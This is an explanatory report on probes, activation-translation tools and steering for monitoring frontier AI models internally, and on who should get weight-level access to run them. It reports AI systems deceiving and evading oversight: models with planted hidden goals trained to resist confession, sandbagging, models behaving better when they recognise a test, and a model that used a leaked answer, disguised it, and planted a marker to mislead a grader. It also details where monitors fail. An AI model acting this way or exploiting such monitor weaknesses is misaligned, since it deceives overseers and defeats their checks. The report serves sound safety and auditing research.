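# Who should hold weight-level access to run internal-state monitors on frontier AI models

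## What is an internal-state monitor, and what is weight-level access?

An internal-state monitor is a tool that reads the computations inside an artificial intelligence (AI) model as it runs, to judge what the model is doing. For example, it may estimate whether a reply is a lie, or whether the model has recognised that it is being tested. Most checks on AI models use only the text they produce. An internal-state monitor needs numbers from inside the model that ordinary users never see. For the most capable models, such as Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini, the developer decides who can access these numbers. Governments, researchers and the companies now debate whether someone outside the developer should have that access, and on what terms.

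A language model is a neural network, a long calculation whose result depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. During training, the developer runs text through the network and gradually adjusts the weights to improve its output. Afterwards the weights normally stay fixed. Anyone with a copy of them can run the model on suitable hardware or train it further, for instance to remove its safeguards. Developers therefore guard the weights, both as trade secrets and for security.

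To answer a question, the model splits the text into tokens (words or parts of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers. The lists go through a stack of layers, often several dozen, and each layer uses its weights to compute new lists from the old ones. The model then uses the last layer's lists to compute a probability for every possible next token. One trip through the stack is called a forward pass. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs another pass, so the reply grows one token at a time.

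Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes activations as the long lists of numbers that come between the words going in and the words coming out. Activations differ with every text, while the weights are the same for every user and every question. They are gone after the computation unless somebody records them. For one token at one layer, activations form a vector, usually written *h*, with thousands of entries in a large model. Interest in reading them has grown because models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. According to Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), this may leave text-only monitors with less to detect.

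### Building a probe

The simplest internal-state monitor is a linear probe. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a logistic regression, a standard statistical method for sorting cases into two classes, on the activations at a single layer and token. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has published a method for building a probe that detects lies.

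Building a monitor begins with labelled examples. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) asked models which country a famous city is in. Some instructions told the model to be honest, some to lie and then confess, and some to lie and stick to it. The researchers count a statement as a lie only if the model believes the opposite, so they kept only the questions that the model answered correctly under neutral instructions. After each answer they asked the model whether it had just lied, and they discarded cases in which it said it had lied after answering honestly. Each remaining example gets a label ℓ, which is 1 for a lie and 0 for an honest reply.

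The researchers then ran these conversations through the model and recorded *h* at one layer, at the token where the model answers yes or no to the question about lying. The probe turns each *h* into a score:

*s* = *w*·*h* + *b*

Here *w* is a list of numbers as long as *h*, the dot means "multiply the matching entries and add up the results", and *b* is a constant. The logistic function σ(*s*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*s*)) converts the score into a number between 0 and 1, which one can read as an estimated probability that the reply is a lie. Fitting the probe means finding the *w* and *b* that bring these estimates as close as possible to the labels. In practice a computer minimises the sum, over all examples, of

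−[ℓ log σ(*s*) + (1 − ℓ) log(1 − σ(*s*))]

which becomes very large when the probe is confident and wrong. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic small, that activations had only two entries and that fitting gave *w* = (2, −1) and *b* = −0.5. A reply with *h* = (1.2, 0.3) would score 2.4 − 0.3 − 0.5 = 1.6, an estimated probability of 0.83. A reply with *h* = (0.2, 0.9) would score −1.0, or 0.27.

Someone still has to choose the score that triggers an alarm. Cooney and colleagues set the threshold so that the probe flagged 1% of replies to a collection of ordinary requests. This choice can greatly affect how much deception a probe catches. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deception by AI agents, includes a probe for falsified statements with an AUROC of 0.979. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen deceptive case scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0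 is perfect. The probe caught 56.8% of the deceptive runs when the threshold allowed false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, but only 18.9% when it allowed them on 1%.

Probes take little extra compute because the forward pass already produces the activations. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that Google has deployed on its Gemini models, though these are meant to detect users who want help with cyberattacks, not deception by the model. The basic version averages *w*·*h* over all the tokens in a text. Other versions use the highest-scoring stretch, so that one harmful passage in a long document is not averaged away. Some probes are much larger than a single *w* and *b*. The most powerful one in *Telling FIBS* is a small neural network that takes activations from six layers and many tokens at once.

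Each probe of this kind is trained for one model. Cooney and colleagues trained new probes for every model they studied, including each variant they had made by further training the same base model. An outsider therefore needs a model's activations both to build a probe and to run it, and probably needs new activations to rebuild it whenever the developer updates the model.

### Translating activations and changing them

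A probe tests for one property, which its builder chose in advance, while other tools describe activations in words. Anthropic's natural language autoencoder uses two extra copies of the model under study. One copy writes a text about an activation, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from that text alone. Training favours texts that allow a close reconstruction. Anthropic warns that the texts can be wrong, sometimes including details that appear nowhere in the conversation. It also warns that the method generates hundreds of tokens per activation, which takes too much computation to run on every token of a long transcript. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained models to answer plain-English questions about activations they receive as input. In one test, the oracle had to name a secret word that the model under study would hint at but never say.

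These translators require more from the developer than a probe does. A probe's builder can work from a file of recorded activations, but building a natural language autoencoder requires the weights, because both of its parts start out as copies of the target model.

Steering goes further and changes the activations, to see how the behaviour changes. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it". The translated activations suggested that the model already planned to end the next line with "rabbit". The researchers rewrote that translation to be about a mouse, turned both versions back into activations, and took the difference Δ. They then added it to the model's own activation at the line break:

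*h* → *h* + α‖*h*‖ Δ/‖Δ‖

The bars stand for the length of a vector, and α sets the strength of the push. The steering worked about half the time, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, which is evidence that the signal helped produce the rhyme. Steering is also used in safety testing. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* gives the motivating example of a team at Anthropic that steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 to suppress evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested.

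### Levels of access

The usual terms for levels of access come from software testing and security. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) applied them to AI. With black-box access, an outsider can send inputs and see outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal signals, such as the probabilities of the next token. With white-box access, an outsider can see all the weights, activations and gradients (numbers that show how a small change in each weight would alter the result) and can train the model further.

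Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, combined these terms with information and time, which evaluators also need, to define three levels of access. They wanted to clarify what counts as "appropriate" access for outside evaluators, which the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for but doesn't define. Each level includes the access of the level below, and they matched each to one of the standards the code names.

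| Level | Access to the model | Information about the model | Time | Standard in the EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: queries and outputs, including the model's written reasoning and versions without safety training | Minimal | At least 20 business days | "Best practice" |
| AL2 | Grey-box: also token probabilities, control over how the software picks tokens, and further training on the evaluator's own data | Substantial | At least 20 business days | "State of the art" |
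| AL3 | White-box: also full access to activations and gradients | Comprehensive | More than 20 business days | "More innovative" |

Probes fit awkwardly into this scheme. Charnock and colleagues class observing inner activations as grey-box access, and being able to view and change all of them as white-box access. But their list of what an evaluator receives at AL2 leaves out activations, which appear only at AL3. They also wrote, in January 2026, that outside evaluators had not yet piloted white-box access on closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private.

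The colour scheme also doesn't show whether an outsider can copy the weights, which matters a good deal for security. Casper and colleagues describe "de facto white-box" access, under which an outsider can indirectly run any analysis that full white-box access permits but cannot copy the weights. Weight-level access is the ability to run one's own analysis on a model's weights and activations, with or without holding a copy.

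In practice, a developer that offers an outsider "access" for the purpose of monitoring could mean any of these:

- A copy of the weights. The outsider can run any analysis at any time without the developer watching, and so can anyone who steals the copy.
- Permission to run code on the machines where the developer keeps the weights. Probes, translators and steering are all possible, within whatever limits the developer sets. Secure enclaves, which are hardware that hides a computation from the machine's owner, are one proposed way to arrange this.
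- Recorded activations, which the developer sends over. These are enough to train and run a probe but not to steer. The outsider has to trust that they came from the right model and the right text.
- The monitor's scores alone. The developer gives away very little, and the outsider has to take the probe, the threshold and the identity of the model on trust.

Only the copy and the permission to run code amount to weight-level access.

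### Who does what

People arguing about access can easily confuse four roles: storing the weights (custody), running the monitor (operation), seeing the results (reading), and being able to respond to an alarm, such as by stopping the model (action). Google fills all four roles for the Gemini probes, but different organizations can also hold them. For example, a developer could keep the weights on its own servers, a private evaluator could run a lie probe there, and a government institute could receive the scores, with the developer having agreed to suspend the model if the institute tells it to. The developer would then have custody, the evaluator would handle operation, and the institute would have reading and action without handling the weights.

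Existing software already separates operating a monitor from acting on its results. *Undercurrent* (2026) runs user-supplied probes on live models. An "inline" probe can cut off the model's output mid-reply, while an "asynchronous" one only observes. Anthropic's plans for outside evaluators also divide the roles. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, the company said it would embed evaluators from several organisations, with access to its systems and data comparable to that of its internal risk teams. The evaluators are to verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor key metrics. That is a reader's job, perhaps with some operation, and the listed duties do not include stopping a model.

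How much access an outsider needs also depends on the task. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a Google-supported report for the British defence think tank RUSI, lists three functions of outside assessors, taken from the industry's Frontier Model Forum: confirming that the developer's own evaluations are sound, applying independent methods, and adding to the developer's capacity. For internal-state monitors, it is more useful to distinguish three jobs.

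One way to use a monitor is in a one-off test. The evaluator builds a probe or another tool, applies it to a fixed version of the model, usually before release, and writes a report. Access can end when the test does, but that may be too soon. Charnock and colleagues note that outside evaluators had only about a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

An outsider could also check the developer's own monitor. This requires the existing probe, its threshold, and a set of honest and deceptive replies that the developer has not seen. Small errors can change the results. When Cooney and colleagues re-examined a published lie detector from the evaluator Apollo Research, they found a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold. The original study had reported that the detector caught at least 96% of deceptive replies at a 1% false-alarm rate. After the correction, it caught 73.2%.

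The most demanding job is running a monitor continuously while the model serves its users. The monitor becomes part of the developer's production system. *Undercurrent* describes how a single forward pass in such a system mixes pieces of many people's requests, and how the mixture changes at every step, so the software has to track which activations belong to which request. An outsider doing this job would continuously handle data from real conversations and would need to refit the probe for new versions of the model before they were deployed.

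## What do readings from inside a model reveal that its outputs do not?

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes black-box access, which provides no internal readings, as typical of current third-party evaluations. Two papers from 2024 set out the main positions on whether this access is enough.

Casper and colleagues argued that auditors need more than a model's outputs. A language model accepts so many inputs that an auditor can try only a tiny fraction of them and has to guess which ones matter. Guessing works badly for rare failures such as backdoors, where a model misbehaves only after a particular trigger. A developer that knows the test questions can also train the model to answer them well while the underlying flaw remains. With white-box access, which includes the model's weights and internal activations, an auditor can use gradients to search efficiently for inputs that cause failures,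 study the mechanisms behind a bad answer, and train the model further to see whether it has dangerous abilities that it doesn't normally show. The researchers also wanted auditors to have "outside-the-box" access to materials such as code, documentation and training data.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) defends black-box access as the minimum that every auditor should get, and argues that it suits AI well. A model's answers are direct evidence of how it behaves, which the paper considers more conclusive than evidence from other kinds of access. The same test works on systems with different designs and after the developer changes the training process. It is cheap enough to repeat often and doesn't expose trade secrets. Cen and Alur treat an audit as a hypothesis test. The auditor starts from a presumption, for example that the system complies with the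 law, and rejects it if a compliant system would be very unlikely to give the answers collected. The auditor chooses the threshold for "very unlikely", which sets the rate of false accusations.

Cen and Alur accept that black-box access doesn't suffice in every context, and they suggest adding word probabilities in some cases. They mainly doubt that auditors often need the whole training pipeline. Their case study was a New York City law on bias in automated hiring tools, where the outputs do the harm. A tool that unfairly recommends fewer women is biased whatever happens inside it. A deceptive model, however, could give the same answers as an honest one for as long as someone is testing it. The case for internal access therefore depends on whether models hide things in this way and whether internal readings would show it.

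### The 2025 auditing game

Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran a blind test of this kind in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They gave a model the secret goal of getting high scores from reward models, the programs that grade a language model's answers during training. They then asked four teams to investigate the model.

*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes how to plant such a goal in three stages. The researchers first trained the model on invented documents about 52 biases that reward models supposedly have. One supposed bias is rating recipes more highly if they include chocolate, even where chocolate makes no sense. The researchers then trained the model to exploit all but five of these biases in its own answers, and finally to resist attempts to make it confess. The model also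 exploited the five biases left out of the second stage, which suggests that it had learned a general goal and not only a list of habits.

*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that a team with the weights and the training data uncovered the original model's objective, while the team that could only query the model did not. This result alone can't show how much the weights contributed, because the training data included documents that described the biases one by one. A search for "chocolate" might have led an investigator almost straight to the answer.

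Later experiments help to separate the two. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* replaced the human teams with AI agents, which can play the same game many times without remembering the answer. A single agent won 13% of the time, and combining the findings of many agents run in parallel raised the rate to 42%. The researchers had also used this game to develop the agents, which may have inflated the scores. Interpretability tools and a search tool for the training data were both key to winning. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then found that agents with a natural language autoencoder, the tool that translates activations into text, could succeed on a similar task without access to any training data. So internal readings can sometimes replace the data that made the original game easier.

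Black-box methods sometimes revealed information about the original model's biases. One method was to have the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, because its training in secrecy may not cover that role. This revealed something about the biases in 1.2% of samples. Having the model continue a text about "the assistant" in the third person worked in 11.4%. Neither method worked on the replica, an altered version of the open-weight model Llama 3.3 70B, after its third stage of training.

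Sheshadri and colleagues then examined the replica with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks an activation down into thousands of features that each tend to respond to particular content. One feature became active on the invented documents and when the model acted on planted biases by inserting a country's population, adding needless decimal places or recommending a film. This suggests that the model had linked these very different habits. In the original Llama model, the feature responds mainly to chemistry and other technical text. The researchers didn't run a new game and couldn't say whether the feature would have led an auditor to the goal.

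An auditor may not need activations. *Diff Mining* (2026) found several of the planted biases by looking at how further training had shifted the probabilities of particular words. The words that stood out included "chocolate" and "Kotlin", a programming language, which appear in different biases. Access to word probabilities exposes much less of a model than access to its weights.

A larger comparison was less favourable to internal tools. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours such as flattery or a secret geopolitical loyalty, and had an AI agent investigate them with various tools. Using ordinary chat alone, the agent identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, a black-box method in which a second model wrote many varied openings for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Internal tools helped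 on some models but did worse than the best black-box tools. One internal tool, which steered the model towards honesty, lowered the success rate to 22.3%. The agent often failed to draw the right conclusion from useful evidence, so these results may understate what skilled people could do with the same tools.

Other auditing games had mixed results. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, found probes better than black-box methods at spotting models that hide their abilities, but the probes also gave false alarms and the auditors lost the game. Models that don't try to hide are much easier to catch. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's pre-release audit on three models trained to sabotage the company openly. A person working with an auditing agent caught all three and didn't flag either of two harmless models.

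### Models that recognise a test

Black-box testing has a more basic weakness if a model can tell when someone is testing it. This is the main argument of Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026), written with the auditing institute AVERI. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it tests models for the leading developers and would receive the access it recommends.

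A little arithmetic shows the problem. Suppose a model misbehaves at a rate *d* when it treats a situation as real, and at a lower rate *t* when it treats it as a test. If the model recognises a share *a* of the auditor's scenarios as tests, the auditor will measure a rate of

*m* = *a*·*t* + (1 − *a*)·*d*

With *d* = 10%, *t* = 2% and *a* = 0.75, the auditor measures 4%. If the model rarely mistakes real use for a test, its true rate in use is close to 10%. Running more scenarios makes the 4% more precise but brings it no closer to 10%. This is a serious problem for the hypothesis test that Cen and Alur propose, because such a test assumes the sampled answers resemble those in real use. To correct the error, an auditor could estimate *a*, or could prevent the model from recognising the test and measure *d* directly.

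Apollo Research and OpenAI tried something close to the second approach on OpenAI's o3. They edited the model's written reasoning and measured how often it took covert actions, such as withholding relevant information. When they removed passages in which o3 speculated that it was in a test, the rate rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages, it fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. (The starting rates differ, presumably because these passages can be removed only from reasoning that already contains them.) The researchers had to read and edit the reasoning but didn't need the model's activations. Apollo points out, however, that standard black-box access doesn't allow this editing.

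Editing the text only works if the model writes down its suspicion. Anthropic looked for unwritten suspicion in Claude Mythos Preview, a model it released to selected organisations in April 2026, and reported the results in the system card, which describes the model's abilities and risks. The researchers used conversations from automated behaviour tests, excluding those in which the scenario itself mentioned testing or monitoring. An AI grader checked each of the model's turns for open mentions of being tested. To look for hidden awareness, the researchers took the activation at a single token just before each reply began, translated it into text and checked that text for signs such as a reference to a safety evaluation.

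The study found no evaluation awareness in 83.0% of turns, unclear signs in 9.4%, and awareness of some kind in 7.6%. Only the activations showed awareness in 6.5% of turns, only the written text did in 0.8%, and both did in 0.3%. An auditor who read everything the model wrote would therefore have found awareness in 1.1% of turns and missed it in another 6.5%.

The internal reading also missed nearly three quarters of the cases of test awareness that anyone could read in the text. The model openly mentioned being tested in 1.1% of turns, but the translated activations clearly showed awareness in only 0.3%. One likely reason is that the researchers looked at a single token before the reply, when the model may not yet have become suspicious. Based on these figures, an auditor would want both the text and the activations.

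In one of the system card's examples, a user of a fictional darknet marketplace asks the model to buy weapons-grade uranium. The model refuses, and its reasoning discusses the real dangers of nuclear proliferation, but the translated activations include the phrase "safety evaluation context with escalating user manipulation". The written reasoning alone gives no sign that the model might have recognised a test.

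To check whether the translation tool was producing false positives, Anthropic applied the same method to 465 transcripts of its staff using Claude for programming. Only seven of about 2,700 turns (roughly 0.3%) showed hidden awareness. This suggests that the 6.5% figure isn't mostly noise, although the company notes that false positives may be more common in real conversations with higher stakes. Anthropic also built a simple probe for evaluation awareness, but it was noisy and agreed only weakly with the translated activations, so it is hard to say which of the two measures awareness, if either does.

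Apollo Research also cites a later Anthropic result, in which translated activations showed signs of evaluation awareness 16% of the time, although the model never mentioned it. The 16% and the 6.5% come from different studies, so they can't show a trend. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that a later model, Claude Mythos 5, still showed significant rates of evaluation awareness and of reasoning about being graded, and didn't always put either into words.

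It is less clear how much this awareness changes a model's behaviour. To find out, Anthropic steered an early version of Mythos Preview away from recognising tests. The researchers derived the direction to suppress by comparing pairs of prompts, such as one in which an agent recognises a test and one in which it doesn't. As a control, they did the same with irrelevant pairs, such as a train arriving and a train leaving.

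Misbehaviour rose moderately. The largest effect was on the model's willingness to help people misuse it, while the effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation were small. On a ten-point scale for deception, no transcript scored above 4 even after steering. The steered model still misbehaved less often than two earlier Claude models without steering. Black-box tests therefore seem to have understated Mythos Preview's misbehaviour but not to have missed anything dramatic. By the same reasoning, the understatement is larger for o3, because removing the suspicion nearly doubled its rate of covert actions.

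These measurements needed different kinds of access:

| Measurement | Access needed |
|---|---|
| Open mentions of being tested in Mythos Preview | The model's replies and written reasoning |
| o3's covert actions with edited reasoning | The ability to read and edit the written reasoning |
| Hidden awareness in Mythos Preview (6.5%) and in the later study (16%) | Activations, plus the weights to build the translation tool |
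| Misbehaviour in Mythos Preview with awareness suppressed | The ability to change activations while the model runs |

### Accidents and intentions

Internal readings may also help explain actions visible in the text. In one test, Anthropic told Mythos Preview not to read certain database records because they contained the answer to its task. While fixing another problem, the model wrote an overly broad search that returned the answer. It used the answer without telling anyone. It then widened the margin of error around the answer and wrote in its reasoning that the range should look "tight but not implausibly tight".

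The written reasoning was enough to expose the cover-up. The activations helped show whether the model had meant to find the answer. Features related to cheating became active only after the answer had appeared, and nothing suspicious was active while the model was writing the search. This suggests that the leak was an accident and that the dishonesty began afterwards. A regulator or a court might treat an accidental leak differently from the dishonesty that followed.

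In another case, the model received a training task with instructions not to use macros, which are small programs inside a document. It used them anyway and added a variable called "No_macro_used", set to true, which had no function in the program. The model wrote nothing about why, but the translated activations referred to a "compliance marker" and to a grader that the model might mislead. A person reading the code might have suspected the same thing, and Anthropic didn't test whether these internal signs of awareness had caused the behaviour.

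### How developers use internal monitors now

Developers have started to run internal monitors, such as Google's cyberattack probes for Gemini, on live products. Kramár and colleagues note that checking every conversation with a second, equally capable language model could double the cost of running the service. Their best probes were about as accurate as Gemini models given the same job, at less than one ten-thousandth of the cost. Results improved further when the probe decided the clear cases and sent the uncertain ones, fewer than 10%, to a language model. Attackers who adapted their requests to get past the monitor still succeeded about as often as before.

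The Gemini probes, however, reveal little about hidden thoughts. They classify the user's request, which anyone can read, so here reading activations is mainly a way to classify text with less compute. Google's researchers could also check the probes against examples whose correct answers they knew. Someone looking for deception by the model itself usually doesn't know the correct answers for real conversations.

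According to Lindsey, Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but its interpretability team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Recent models have made better monitors more urgent. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic also uses interpretability to investigate incidents, including cases in which its models attacked real computer systems.

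The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) describes many AI monitoring techniques as new and their limits as poorly understood. These limits matter most inside the companies that develop AI. According to monika_j and Hobbhahn's *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (2026), AI monitors, often built from the developers' own models, are now the main oversight of the AI agents that developers use internally.

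Nearly all the evidence about hidden awareness in leading models comes from the companies that make them. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic trained the model, built the translation tool, chose the scenarios and published the percentages. Apollo Research's argument for deeper access relies on Anthropic's figures for unwritten awareness. The figures are unflattering to Anthropic, which is some reason to believe them, but readers can't know what the company measured and left out. Outsiders can run similar experiments on open-weight models such as Llama, as the UK institute and its partners did in their sandbagging game. Those experiments test the methods but can't confirm a number for Claude or GPT. To check the 6.5%, an outsider would need the test conversations, the activations, and either Anthropic's translation tool or the weights to build another one.

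Apollo Research proposes a rule of parity. If a developer's own evaluators used a certain kind of access, outside evaluators should get access that works equally well, unless the developer can show that the outside evaluators don't need it or that another kind of access would be enough. Under that rule, an outside evaluator of Mythos Preview could have asked for the model's activations and a way to suppress its awareness of being tested.

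## How deep must access go, and how far can the readings be trusted?

An outsider with access to activations might get them from one layer or all of them, and for a hundred replies or a million. Goyal and colleagues measured how much each addition helps by varying three resources together: access to the model, data (how many queries or transcripts the auditor has) and compute (measured by the size of the auditor's probe). For each combination, they trained a probe 64 times with different random draws and recorded how well it did the audit. If a developer refuses to show a layer, an auditor can use these results to look up how many extra transcripts would make up for it, or whether any number would. The scores are minimums, because an auditor with a better method might do more with the same resources.

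### Three audits

In the fairness audit, the researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers on invented data about two groups, A and B. From between 4 and 100 queries, the auditor had to estimate

Δ = |average prediction for A − average prediction for B|

Seeing inside the classifier reduced the average error of this estimate by only 0.01 to 0.03. A larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, and more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 if the probe was large enough to use them. The gap is a difference between two averages of the outputs, so the auditor can estimate it from the outputs alone. This supports the position that Cen and Alur took on hiring tools, though Cen also co-wrote the newer study.

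Internal access mattered much more for catching a dishonest developer. In this setting, the auditor sends a query *x*, and the developer may secretly report the model's response to a different input. To make the false response plausible, the researchers chose a substitute that was as close to *x* as possible but produced the opposite prediction with similar confidence. With predictions alone, the auditor's AUROC stayed at 0.50, which is chance, however much data or compute it had. On average, seeing the raw score behind the prediction added 0.08, the hidden layer nearest the output 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing and the layer nearest the input 0.05. The layer nearest the input probably retains information about the query that later layers lose.

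An outsider who receives recorded activations from a developer can therefore use those from an early layer to partly check that the recordings came from the agreed text. Even with these gains, the average AUROC is only about 0.69, though that average includes auditors with a single query per model. The classifiers were also tiny, with five inputs and three hidden layers, so the figure may not hold for a language model.

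The lie-detection audit did use language models: four open-weight ones from Mistral, Google, Meta and Alibaba, with 24 to 72 billion weights. A user asks whether a statement is true, such as "Bishkek is a name of a city." Separate instructions tell the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive. The researchers counted a wrong answer as a lie only if the model had been told to deceive and normally got that statement right. The probe received the question and the reply but not the instructions. This table shows its average AUROC across the four models, using the largest probe:

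| What the auditor sees | 100 transcripts | 1,000 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply text | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Also a summary of word probabilities | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Also the hidden layer nearest the output | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Also five deeper layers | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Averaged over all settings, access to the hidden layer nearest the output adds about 0.13 to the score, and each further layer adds 0.01 or less. More transcripts help an auditor who can't see any hidden layer, but they don't fully make up for the lack of access. The score is 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layer, compared with 0.92 with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer. Even the score of 0.90 requires access to word probabilities, which many developers don't give to outsiders.

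How well extra transcripts make up for not seeing a hidden layer varies a lot between models. On Qwen, Alibaba's model, 100 transcripts with one hidden layer gave a score of 0.98, while 3,000 transcripts without it gave only 0.88. On Mistral, the larger set without the layer did better than the smaller set with it, 0.88 against 0.85. Results on Mistral also kept improving as the auditor saw deeper layers. A regulator that fixed the number of layers after testing one model could therefore require too much or too little access to the next.

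More compute made little difference. A probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035, and logistic regression did about as well as the small neural networks. Extracting the activations for all four models took 2.4 hours of processor time on high-end GPUs.

The experiment probably understates what an auditor can do with text. The probe received each reply as a compressed count of its words, which loses their order. A language model reading the same reply could recognize that Bishkek is a city. General knowledge wouldn't expose a lie about something that can't be checked outside the audited model, such as its own goals.

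### Lies of a new kind

The most serious limit appeared when Goyal and colleagues tested their probes on lies the probes hadn't been trained on. With full access and all the data, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67.

The transcripts came from Liars' Bench, a collection of lies and honest replies from open-weight models that Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues released in 2025. They had found that existing lie detectors systematically fail on some types of lie, especially where the transcript alone doesn't reveal the lie. Goyal and colleagues used three types to test their probes. In one, a user states a harmful purpose and asks whether the model knows the answer to a dangerous question, and the model falsely says no. In another, the model deliberately gives the wrong letter in a multiple-choice question about weapons. In the third, the "convincing game", it describes itself as the opposite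 of what it normally says it is, for example as selfish when it normally says it is supportive. The scores with full access varied widely:

| Type of lie | Llama | Mistral | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denying knowledge | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.87 | No data |
| Denying knowledge, compared only with honest denials | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.62 | No data |
| Choosing a wrong answer | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.74 | No data |
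| Misdescribing itself | 0.81 | No data | No data | 0.79 |

Qwen's 0.87 is less encouraging than it looks, because most of the honest replies in that set say that the model does know the answer, so a probe can do well by separating "yes" from "no". When both the lies and the honest replies deny knowledge, the score drops to 0.62, although that comparison includes only 47 honest replies.

For wrong answers, more access sometimes made the probe worse. On Llama the score fell from 0.57 with word probabilities to 0.49 with all the hidden layers, and on Mistral from 0.56 to 0.47. When the probe used hidden layers, more training data also lowered its average score on new types of lie, although it helped in some cases. The researchers attribute this to overfitting. A probe with thousands of internal numbers as input can pick up whatever marks out the lies in its training set, including features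 unrelated to lying.

One likely cause is the instruction to lie. It was not part of the probe's input, but it was in the model's context, so the activations could carry traces of it. A probe might then detect that someone had told the model to deceive, rather than the deception itself. Such a probe would score very well on instructed lies but be of little use against a model that deceives without being told to. This explanation fits the results on Llama, where the best transfer was to the convincing game, in which some of the instructions also tell the model to lie.

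Other comparisons suggest that internal access brings a smaller or less reliable gain than 0.99 implies. According to Goyal and colleagues, Parrack, Attubato and Heimersheim (2025) found that white-box probes were only weakly better than black-box methods at detecting deception. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) tested lie detectors on models whose training makes them censor their answers, so the researchers didn't need to tell them to lie. Asking the model to classify its own reply worked well. Probes were also effective, and their main advantage was that they needed less compute and ran faster.

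An auditor could respond by building several probes. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compared 2,000 linear probes and found that the choice of system prompt explained 70.6% of the variation in their performance, far more than the choice of layer or training data. The best single probe improved on the baseline by 0.032, and matching a probe to each type of deception could raise that improvement to 0.108. However, the researchers picked the matching probes after seeing the results, while an auditor would have to know in advance which kind of deception to look for.

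### Training on a wider variety of lies

Hollinsworth and colleagues got much better transfer a month before Goyal's study appeared. They trained probes on 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources, including deception games, pressure to lie and false reports of a software tool's output. They tested the probes on AI agents doing ordinary computer tasks while secretly pursuing a second task. On one set of scenarios, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.987, against 0.977 for the best monitor that read the agent's actions. Detection improved as they added training data.

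The two studies' findings on the value of more data probably differ because they added different kinds of data. Goyal's largest training sets contained many replies to the same few hundred statements, all with one kind of lie. Hollinsworth's team took an equal share from every source, so adding data didn't make the probe specific to one setting.

The agent in these tests was also instructed to carry out the sabotage, so the probes may have picked up traces of the instruction rather than the sabotage itself. The scoring partly guards against this, because the researchers counted everything the agent did before it began the secret task as honest. A probe that detected only the instruction would have raised false alarms on those steps. The rival monitors weren't given the agent's written reasoning, so the comparison doesn't show that probes beat a monitor that has it.

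A test with hidden goals provides stronger evidence. The researchers took two models that both denied having a particular goal, but one was lying, because its training had given it that goal. The visible transcripts had the same structure, so a reader couldn't have told them apart from the text. The probe distinguished them with an AUROC of 0.995, catching 94% of the lies with 3% false alarms. Cooney and colleagues had earlier found probes ineffective in this setting.

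The method also changes what access an outsider has to request. After each action, the researchers inserted a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" They computed the probe's score with the answer "Yes." and again with "No.", then took the difference to cancel whatever the rest of the conversation adds to both scores. A recording of the model's normal activity doesn't contain these readings, so somebody has to run the model again on the altered transcript. In one set of long tasks, general questions caused too many false alarms, and the researchers had to ask specifically about a hidden side task.

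### Knowing what counts as deception

Every score so far depends on labels marking which replies are deceptive. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), all of Google DeepMind, argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception, the most worrying kind. They define it as a system systematically trying to create a false belief to achieve something.

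A model can mislead people without intending to. Smith and colleagues describe a model that learned to summarise loan applications in a simulated bank. Its training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, and a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from disfavoured countries in more critical language, which got past the monitor. It may have planned this, or it may have acquired a habit of writing critically about some applicants without representing the reason. The summaries look the same in either case, and a probe that detects one cause might miss the other.

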